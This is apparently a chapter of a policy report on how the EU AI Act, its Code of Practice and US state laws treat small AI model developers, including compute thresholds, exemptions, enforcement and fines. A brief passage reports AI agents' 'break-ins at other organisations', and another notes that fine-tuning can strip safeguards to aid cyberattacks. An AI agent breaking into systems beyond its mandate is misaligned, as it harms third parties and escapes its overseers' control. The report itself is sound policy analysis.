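The company must still run its own evaluations, monitor the model, report serious incidents and write a Model Report, which must now also justify the comparison. But it can skip the outside evaluation, including the search for evaluators, which alone could take about four weeks. This would help a small company more than asking the AI Office for support, which the Office does not have to give.

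The relief can also end. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

#### Why a new entrant may have no reference model

A hypothetical company with 120 employees has trained its first systemic-risk model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its previous model took 2 × 10^24.

The company has full information about its previous model, but the comparison fails because the new model is more capable and will score higher. That smaller model may not be eligible for the comparison anyway, because the chapter's glossary generally defines "model" as one with systemic risk.

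The company could instead look at a closed model from a large developer. The AI Office may already have a Model Report on that model, but the company can see only the model's public test scores and whatever else the developer publishes. The Code does not require complete visibility, so the company could argue that this information is enough. It would have to do so without the weights or full details of the safeguards, and allow a wide margin for what it did not know.

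A downloadable model is a more promising comparison. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and has public weights and a long technical paper. Because it was on the market before July 2025, the Code does not require proof of a full assessment. But a model trained by a competent company in 2026 would probably score higher than one from 2024, even with less compute, and would then fail the benchmark condition.

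A newer downloadable model might be a closer match, but it qualifies only if its developer has completed a full assessment under the Code and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. A developer that has not signed the Code is unlikely to have done so, and an outsider may not be able to find out whether it has.

An established developer has fewer problems when it releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. It has a reference model and full information about it, and the new model probably has lower benchmark scores. The company of 120 would gain the same advantage with its second systemic-risk model only if that model was no more capable than its first. The relief therefore helps small companies that add cheaper models to their range more than those that keep trying to build more capable ones.

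A small company could avoid the problem by working with a larger one. The drafters encouraged signatories to share information relevant to systemic risk, and a partner that shared its model's weights and assessment could give the smaller company a usable reference model. Few large developers would do this for a competitor, though they might for a company they had invested in.

The Commission has recognised that newcomers are in a difficult position. In its guidelines, it promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not released a systemic-risk model before 2 August 2025, especially to help them release their models on time. The promise applies to companies of any size, but the Commission did not specify any duties it would relax.

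### Models weaker than a free download

The security duties in Commitment 6 of the Code do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. People have little reason to steal a model when they can download a more capable one.

This exemption is easier for a newcomer to use than the "similarly safe or safer" label because it requires only a comparison of capabilities. The newcomer does not need full visibility into the other model, and no one needs to have assessed that model's risks.

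How soon a company qualifies depends on how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap was about three months on average. A year earlier, its estimate was about a year. The next table shows when a better downloadable model would appear under each estimate if the gap stayed constant.

| Company's model compared with the best closed model | Gap of 3 months | Gap of 12 months |
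|---|---|---|
| Level with it | 3 months after release | 12 months after release |
| 2 months behind | 1 month after release | 10 months after release |
| 6 months behind | Already available at release | 6 months after release |

If the best downloadable models are three months behind the frontier, a company that is six months behind would usually qualify for the exemption when it releases its model. A company at the frontier would need full protection at first but might be able to drop it within months. These are rough averages, because developers release downloadable models at irregular intervals and some are much better than the previous ones. A company that wants the exemption during training would also have to judge how capable its unfinished model is, since Commitment 6 covers unreleased models too.

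The drafters did not define "inferior", name a benchmark, or say whether the model must be worse at everything or only overall. Suppose a company's model is worse than a downloadable one at mathematics, writing and most programming, but better at finding security flaws. A criminal group might well want to steal it. A careful company would therefore compare the models on each of the main systemic risks before relying on the exemption.

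The glossary may limit "model" to systemic-risk models here too. In that case, a downloadable model trained with less than 10^25 operations would not count, even if it were better than the company's own. That would make little sense, since the downloadable model would be just as attractive to a thief. Still, a company would be safer comparing its model with one above the threshold.

The exemption also removes only a commitment in the Code, and Article 55 of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model. A company could reasonably argue that a model weaker than one already free to download needs little protection, but the AI Office may disagree. The company would still need ordinary security for its customers' data.

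The same test results could help the company contest its classification. If a downloadable model is better than the company's own but well behind the leading models, the company's model is clearly not among the most advanced. Before hiring a security team, a small company should therefore consider whether it can leave the systemic-risk class.

### Security measures that suit the organisation

A signatory that does not qualify for the exemption may still replace any of the security measures listed in Appendix 4 of the chapter, which pairs each measure with a security objective. Measure 6.2 allows this, for example because of the signatory's organisation or digital infrastructure, as long as the replacement achieves the same objective.

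This could help a small laboratory that rents its computers and gives few people access to the weights. The replacements in this table are illustrative and do not come from the Code.

| Objective | Measure in the Code | Possible replacement at a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent copying of weights to unmanaged devices | Access controls on every device that stores them, with alerts for copying | Keep the weights in one locked cloud account from which no employee can download them |
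| Prevent physical access to machines that hold the weights | Restrict access to data centres and inspect them regularly | Rely on the cloud provider's controls and check its independent audit reports |
| Respond quickly to malicious activity | A security team that monitors alerts and handles incidents | Hire an outside firm to monitor alerts day and night, with authority to shut down access |

Some measures already let signatories use judgement. They hire outside security reviewers, stage mock attacks and offer rewards for reported flaws "as appropriate" to the systemic risks. They may also introduce the required protections in stages as a model becomes more capable during training, which spreads the cost.

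The company has to explain in its Model Report why each replacement is as good as the listed measure. For a company without a security specialist, following the list may be easier than defending an alternative. Small companies also have weaknesses that a shorter list of devices does not fix. If one engineer manages the cloud account, approves access and reads the alerts, that engineer can steal the weights or make a mistake that nobody notices.

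Measure 6.2 therefore saves a small company money mainly where it replaces equipment or staff that the company does not have.

### Open-source models

For ordinary models, the largest exemption from the documentation duties depends on whether the company releases the model as open source. An open-source provider is exempt from both documentation duties and, if it is outside the EU, from the duty to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The last exemption can matter to a small foreign developer with no European office.

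The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or imposes extra conditions on companies with more than a certain number of users. A licence may still include reasonable safety restrictions.

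The provider also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly:

- It loses the exemption if commercial users have to pay, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site.
- It also loses the exemption if users must hand over personal data, unless the provider uses the data only for security and not for profit.
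- It keeps the exemption if it sells optional support or a premium version with extra features.

A start-up can therefore give away a model and earn money from services around it. But if it charges large customers for a commercial licence, it must prepare the required documentation.

The only allowance for size here is that the Commission does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation. A company of eight people could therefore charge another company of eight for its model and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it charged a company of 15.

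The open-source exemption mainly saves a provider from compiling a record for regulators of how it trained and tested the model, which a small team might otherwise need several days or weeks to reconstruct. The provider must still publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. Customers would have received much of this anyway.

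All of this relief ends when a model becomes a systemic-risk model. Suppose a company of 40 people releases an open-source model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. The company needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If its next model takes 1.1 × 10^25 operations, it must also write both sets of documentation and meet the Article 55 duties, even under the same licence. If the Commission then accepted that the model posed no systemic risk, the exemption would apply again.

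Publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model makes some of the company's duties easier to meet and others harder. The security duties in Commitment 6 end once the weights are public, because they no longer need protection from theft. Publication is also one of the ways the Code allows a company to give evaluators access. But the company's safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how it releases the model, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore them. The company also cannot recall copies others have downloaded. For a powerful model, these problems could far outweigh what a small company saves on security.

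### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most small companies take an existing general-purpose model and train it further on legal documents, medical texts or examples in their own language, rather than training one from scratch. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

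The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table gives approximate costs at $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the same assumptions as in the earlier estimate for 10^25 operations.

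| Original model | Modification that passes the test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 operations, like DeepSeek's V3 | More than 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 5 × 10^25 operations | More than 1.7 × 10^25 | $35 million |
| Unknown, systemic-risk model | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| Unknown, other model | More than 3.3 × 10^22 | $70,000 |

A company that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3 uses less than 1% of the original compute, which is far below the limit. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present, so this rule probably spares more small companies from the duties on model providers than all the SME allowances combined.

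The substitute limit in the last row can be much lower than the real one, which is a risk for small companies. If the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, the real limit would be about 1.7 × 10^24, or $3.5 million of computing. A company that could neither find nor estimate the original model's training compute would reach the substitute limit after spending about $70,000. Small companies can reduce this risk by choosing a model whose developer publishes its training compute, or by estimating the figure from the model's size and training data.

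A company that modifies an ordinary model enough to become a provider has to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. However, Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains that the company does not get the extra time to comply, until August 2027, even if the original model was released before August 2025 and so qualifies for it.

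If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the full Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risks.

Modifying a model can also turn it into a systemic-risk model. Suppose a company takes a downloadable model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and trains it with another 4 × 10^24, at a cost of about $8 million. The company becomes the provider because it has used half the original compute. The Commission also counts the compute used to train the original model, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, above the systemic-risk threshold. A small company could reach the threshold this way for well under half the cost of a complete training run.

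The one-third test is only an indication, so a company well below it could still become the provider of a systemic-risk model. For a few thousand euros, a company could strip the safeguards from such a model with a little training and make it much more useful for planning cyberattacks. The training would use very little compute, but it might significantly change the systemic risk, and the Commission's underlying test is whether a modification does that. Most small companies that adapt models for ordinary business uses have little reason to worry about this.

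## Supervision and fines for small providers

A small company decides for itself how much to shorten its Model Report and whether the existence of a better free model exempts it from the Code's security commitment, but the AI Office can check those decisions afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. Formally, these powers are almost the same whatever the provider's size. The maximum fine is much higher for a small model provider than for an equally small company that sells other AI products.

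### The four powers

The AI Office does the daily supervision, and the Commission takes the formal decisions.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Where size enters |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation that the Act requires, and other information needed to check compliance | No mention of size |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | No mention of size |
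| 93 | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No mention of size |
| 101 | Fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Only through the general principle of proportionality |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider informally discuss the provider's practices, as the "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

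The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. There is no minimum deadline. A company with only two people who understand the training records can ask for more time, but it has no right to an extension. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is misleading.

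Testing a model could take up more of a small company's time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page dates its entry into force to 10 August 2026. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that employees have. It may also set a minimum speed for the model's responses and require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and the time limit in its decision. These limits are the same for every provider, so a company with only one infrastructure engineer to set up the access gets no extra allowance.

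Under Article 93, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, which could hurt a small company more than a fine. Google could still sell its other models, but a start-up with only one would have no model left to sell. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and an infringement appears likely at first sight.

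Small providers can also come to the AI Office's attention through reports from others. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Office if its provider withholds information it owes them, and the Office has opened a channel for these complaints and another for whistleblowers.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office used these powers for the first time on 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published an interview on 26 August in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests went out "this week". The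 later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post she wrote the following weekend.

The requests covered two subjects:

- **Safety and security.** The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.
- **Copyright and training data.** It asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The recipients had either not published the summary of their training content or not answered informal questions about copyright.

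The first set covered subjects on which the Code gives small signatories little or no relief.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months. A small company unknown to the AI Office is therefore more likely to get a formal letter than one that has been answering the office's emails. Publishing the summary and replying to informal questions would have kept most companies from getting a letter.

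#### Who received them

Euractiv reported that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. A Commission spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects. Mätzler describes a single type of request, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, which may explain the discrepancy.

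The Commission has not published the recipients' names, countries or sizes. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that they included Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is small, received safety requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The report said the requests came after the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered about their agents' break-ins at other organisations insufficient.

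Some of the others are probably SMEs. The Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk models, so a group of more than 30 must include many that make models without systemic risk. But a missing summary doesn't show that a company is small, since no major provider had published one by January 2026 either. Nobody outside the Commission can say how many SMEs had to reply.

#### A "simple" request

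The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company without a lawyer into thinking a reply is optional. A summary on Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 91, which has no such exception for models, the provider "shall supply the information requested".

Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding. The Commission may intend to do so, but Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not require a second one, so a small provider is safer treating the first request as binding.

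Some recipients may not have had to publish a summary yet. A company that released its only model in June 2025, for example, has until August 2027. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises providers to work out which of their models benefit from this transition period before the AI Office asks.

#### The outcome so far

On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had established no breach, according to Arab 48. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any recipient or fined one. No case yet shows, therefore, how it treats a small provider that does not comply.

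### Two rules for the maximum fine

The highest fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (the European Commission's *Article 101*). The cap is the same whether the company broke a duty, gave a misleading answer, refused access to its model or ignored a measure under Article 93.

Fines for most other breaches of the Act come under Article 99, which national authorities apply. It also sets both a percentage and a fixed sum, and the higher of the two is the limit for large companies. For SMEs, Article 99(6) makes the lower figure the limit. But this covers only "each fine referred to in this Article", according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, so it does not apply to fines under Article 101.

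The effect on a company with 80 staff and a turnover of €20 million is large:

- 3% of €20 million is €0.6 million.
- If the company sells a chatbot built on someone else's model and fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the limit is the lower figure, €0.6 million.
- If it trains its own general-purpose model and fails to publish the summary of its training content, the limit is the higher figure, €15 million, or 75% of a year's sales.

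The 3% figure exceeds the fixed €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so every model provider with a lower turnover has the same maximum fine. The table assumes that companies with up to €50 million in turnover are SMEs and that the company with €150 million is a small mid-cap.

| Turnover | Maximum under Article 101 | As a share of turnover | Maximum under Article 99(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
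| €4 million | €15 million | 375% | €0.12 million |
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% | €0.6 million |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% | €1.5 million |
| €150 million | €15 million | 10% | €4.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 3% | €60 million |

The gap is wider for misleading answers to the authorities. An SME with €20 million in turnover faces a fine of at most 1% of turnover, or €200,000, for misleading a national authority. The maximum for misleading the AI Office about its model is €15 million, 75 times as much.

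Published guidance often gets this wrong. The Future of Life Institute's guide for small companies gives the lower cap as the rule for SMEs without mentioning that model providers are excluded. The Commission's page on its enforcement powers mentions fines of up to 3% of turnover but omits the €15 million. A founder who relied on either would expect a maximum fine of €0.6 million in the example.

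#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change Article 101 or the SME rule in Article 99(6). It added Article 99(6a), which extends the lower cap to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices such as manipulative AI systems. A small mid-cap that engages in one can still be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers reopened the rules on fines for small companies in 2026 but did not extend the lower cap to model providers. They may not have considered the question, since the amending law was mostly about AI systems. Even so, it is now harder to argue that the difference is an oversight the Commission should correct by reading Article 101 generously.

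There is a reasonable case for the fixed sum, because under the lower cap the laboratory with 100 staff, €4 million in revenue and €1 billion in the bank would risk only €120,000, less than 1% of what its final training run might cost. But a €15 million fine would bankrupt a company with the same revenue and €5 million in the bank.

### How large a fine could actually be

The Commission can set a fine below the cap. In deciding the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take "due account" of proportionality and appropriateness. The fine must also be effective and dissuasive. The EU's Court of Justice can review the amount in full and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

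Article 101 gives less weight to a company's size than Article 99 does. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider an SME's economic viability when they impose penalties, and it lists a company's size, turnover and market share among the factors for setting the amount. Article 101 mentions none of these, so a small model provider has to raise them under the general principle of proportionality, and the Commission has more freedom in how it weighs them.

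Proportionality should still matter a lot. If the company with €20 million in turnover published its summary six months late, a €15 million fine would be very hard to defend in court, whereas €100,000 would be 0.5% of its turnover. If the company had hidden a serious incident from the AI Office for six months, the Commission could justify a fine that took a much larger share of turnover. These amounts are only illustrations, because the Commission does not seem to have imposed any fines under Article 101 yet.

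Data protection law gives some idea of how small providers may be fined. Its highest cap is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for companies of every size, and national authorities have often fined small firms a few thousand euros. The Commission has less experience with small firms, since its best-known fines, under competition law, went to large ones. The Commission's guidelines on competition fines allow a reduction, in exceptional cases, for a company that cannot pay, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no such provision.

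#### The right to reply

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Implementing Regulation gives the company at least 21 days to do so in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. A company can ask to see the file, but two features of the procedure are harder on small providers:

- The company itself gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, so a provider that defends itself with its own staff sees less of the evidence.
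- Supporting documents that are not in an EU language need a faithful translation. This could be expensive for a small Chinese or Korean developer whose training records are all in its own language.

The articles on access, proceedings and replies do not set longer deadlines for SMEs, but the Commission can allow more than 21 days.

### What help the AI Office provides

The most visible help covers the whole Act and is open to everyone. The Commission runs the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions, and a Single Information Platform, which has the text of the law and related guidance. Both are useful to a company without a lawyer. Latvijas Banka's *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation* describes the platform.

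The compliance dialogues are more useful because a company can ask about its own model. The Commission describes them mainly as a tool for providers of the most advanced models, so a 20-person company with an ordinary model may not get one. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen also mentioned guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how long evaluation should take.

Member states must run dedicated channels to advise SMEs, and Austria has its own service desk. These services can explain the Act, but national offices do not supervise model providers, and their answers would not bind the AI Office.

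No public report shows that the AI Office has delivered the support for evaluation and monitoring that the Code mentions. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but the adviser may work mainly on the Office's own evaluations. A small company planning a release in 2027 should budget for evaluators without counting on the Office's help.

### Signing the Code or staying out

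Signing the Code of Practice helps a small provider mainly before any dispute starts, because non-signatories can expect more questions. Every formal request brings a deadline and a possible fine for a wrong answer, so a company with one compliance officer has good reason to want fewer requests.

Signing the Code also matters if the Commission decides on a fine, because Article 101 requires it to take into account commitments made in a code. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the fine. A signatory that followed the Code but still fell short of its obligations could argue for a lower fine, while the Commission may treat a signatory's failure to keep its commitments as a reason for a higher one.

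The benefit was probably greatest in the first year, when, according to EUbusiness, the AI Office had promised to work closely with providers, especially signatories. Mätzler describes that period as very cooperative and considers it over.

A small company with an ordinary model gains one advantage by not signing the Code. The Code's copyright chapter makes almost no allowance for size, while a non-signatory can write a copyright policy that fits the little data it collects, as long as the policy complies with the law. If the company also publishes its training-data summary and keeps its documentation ready, it has little to fear from a request for information.

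Deciding whether to sign the Code is harder for a small company with a systemic-risk model. If it doesn't sign, it avoids the commitments of the Safety and Security chapter, including the Model Report. But it must still find its own way to comply with Article 55, without the Code's relief for small signatories or the "similarly safe or safer" label.

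## Exempting small developers altogether

A small company with a systemic-risk model must meet the Article 55 duties whether or not it signs the Code, and the relief it gets for its size mostly affects paperwork and management. Lawmakers could go further and exempt small developers from the main duties. EU governments proposed this in 2022, before the AI Act had a class of systemic-risk models, but later dropped the idea. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that put the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

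### The Council's exemption of 2022

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, had no rules on general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate legislation, added some in its own drafts. Its draft of 13 May 2022, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered "general purpose AI systems" that customers might use for high-risk purposes such as recruitment. Article 4b would have required providers of these systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation for ten years, make the systems accurate and secure, and help other companies that built high-risk products on them.

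Article 55a(3) then provided that these duties "shall not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises". The exemption set no limit on how capable the system could be. Because the SME definition largely ignores capital, a company with 100 staff, low sales and a billion euros in capital could have qualified.

The exemption was still in Article 55a(3) when the Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, as Ufert and Goldberg (2023) confirm in *How SMEs Ought to Operationalize AI Risk Assessments Under the AI Act*. They wrote that the exemption would give SMEs "nearly unchecked opportunities" to develop and deploy general-purpose systems. They did not oppose it, but concluded that companies treated so leniently had a greater need to hold themselves accountable, for example through voluntary impact assessments and clear lines of responsibility. A careless company could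 ignore that advice without breaking the law.

#### What the exemption covered

The exemption covered only Article 4b, so small companies would still have had to comply with the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. A small company that sold its own recruitment software would also have had to meet the ordinary duties for high-risk systems.

Under Article 4c of the May draft, a provider of any size could avoid the Article 4b duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. The duties from which small companies would have been exempt were also unfinished. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Council's December position left a later implementing act to specify how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems.

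Article 4b concerned the use of general-purpose systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and did not require providers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Exempting SMEs from Article 55 today would therefore give up much more protection than the Council was willing to give up in 2022.

The exemption would have caused problems for other small companies, because it also lifted suppliers' duty to help their customers comply. If a 20-person company had built medical software on a 200-person company's system, the smaller company would have had to document the whole product, but its supplier would have had no duty under Article 4b to explain how the system worked.

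Small companies had already raised a similar concern about a broader proposal to take general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* opposed the idea, which it attributed to Big Tech. The alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, argued that such companies depend on models from a handful of suppliers because they lack the means to train their own. Strict duties on suppliers mostly benefit companies in that position.

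#### How it disappeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted its position, and lawmakers soon wanted rules for the models themselves. The exemption came up again in 2023, when Article 55a was on the agenda for the 18 July negotiating session between the Council and the European Parliament (Council of the EU, 2023). The negotiators settled the last political issues, including general-purpose AI, between 6 and 8 December.

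The exemption was gone by 2 February 2024, when the member states' representatives endorsed the final compromise. In that text, *Article 55a* kept only a simplified quality management rule for microenterprises, which is now Article 63. The Digital Omnibus has since extended this rule to all SMEs. Under the article's second paragraph, the simplification does not exempt them from any other requirement.

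The negotiators gave no reason in these texts for dropping the exemption. A likely reason is that the new rules already separated ordinary models from the most capable ones. The duties for ordinary models were fairly light, so small companies had less need of an exemption. For the most capable models, an SME exemption could have excused a company like Mistral from the rules, though it was already training large models with only a few dozen employees at the end of 2023.

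### Two thresholds in three American states

American state lawmakers wrote their laws after the compute threshold had become familiar, and they combined it with a revenue test that determines how much a developer of a very large model has to do.

All three laws use the same two thresholds:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
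- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Duties of every frontier developer | Extra duties above $500 million | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a transparency report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, report to the state on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
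| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework, send the state confidential risk summaries every quarter | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, run an anonymous reporting channel for staff, pay for an independent audit every year | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

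A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under any of the three laws. A developer that passes 10^26 but earns less than $500 million must disclose certain information to the public and the state, but does not have to adopt a safety framework.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, is the oldest of the three. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

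Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its contents as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Developers often publish these facts anyway. Large frontier developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played.

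A small frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the state's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

#### New York

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses California's revenue test instead. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

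Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This leaves nearly every small technology company outside the definition without a size test.

#### Illinois

Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. They start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the whole law, probably confusing it with the audit date. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the law's start a year earlier, with the audits and certain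 other duties coming later.

The 90 days could be tight for a company that has just outgrown the exemption. It would need an auditor who meets the law's standards on competence and conflicts of interest, and a safety framework ready for the audit.

### One company in Brussels and in Sacramento

The 120-person company from the earlier examples trained its first systemic-risk model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Under the EU AI Act, it must meet all the Article 55 duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. It has no duties under California's SB 53, because the model is far below that law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

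If its next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the final run would cost about $250 million at the earlier rates of $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, so the company would need wealthy investors. With that much compute but still few sales, it would be a frontier developer in California, but not a large one.

| | Brussels | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the Commission of the expected compute | Nothing |
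| Safety framework | Required if it signed the Code | Not required |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Required, to the state of the art | Not required |
| Protection against theft | Required | Not required |
| At release | Model Report to the AI Office if it signed the Code | Public transparency report |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
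| Maximum penalty | €15 million | None under SB 53 |

The company has similar reporting duties in the EU and California after something goes wrong. Before that, the EU requires it to look for dangers, while California allows it to release the model without testing for them.

An American exemption may save a small developer little work. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a Californian company with European customers still has to comply with the Act. The exemption helps most if the company stays out of Europe or releases its model there later than at home.

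#### When the company grows

A change in revenue takes effect faster in California than a change in size does in the EU. A company that earns $80 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer under California's law on 1 January 2029. Under the EU's SME rules, it would lose SME status only after exceeding a limit for two accounting periods in a row. Even so, under California's law the company could sell its model to millions of people throughout 2028 without a safety framework.

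The two systems also treat investors differently. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. If a cloud company holds 30% of a laboratory without controlling it, California does not count the cloud company's revenue, but the laboratory would probably lose its SME status in the EU. If one founder controls both a laboratory and a large trading firm, California counts the firm's revenue whatever its business, while the EU would do so only if the two worked in the same or neighbouring markets.

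### Regulating companies instead of models

The state laws still use training compute to decide which developers they cover at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed making the company itself the main target of regulation. The rules would apply to a developer because of its own characteristics and would cover its activities as a whole.

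Part of their case is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question after training. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have stayed below 10^26 operations in training. Lawmakers would also have to define training compute, including whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and failed runs. The European Commission has since answered both questions in its guidelines. This supports the authors' view that such questions can be answered, but it also shows how much detail a regulator has to supply.

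They also argued that some dangers do not come from any single model. Their examples include:

- A foreign government steals a company's secret training method and builds its own model with it.
- An employee sabotages the systems that a company uses to monitor its models.
- A company runs hundreds of small models together, and the group can do what none of them could do alone.

A rule based on the model can miss all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, which American regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They wrote that medicines are different because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier.

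This criticism applies less to the European rules than to a pure compute test. Article 55 also covers the security of the hardware, and under the Code, signatories assign responsibility for risk within the company. But these duties apply only once a company has a systemic-risk model, and they concern the risks of such models.

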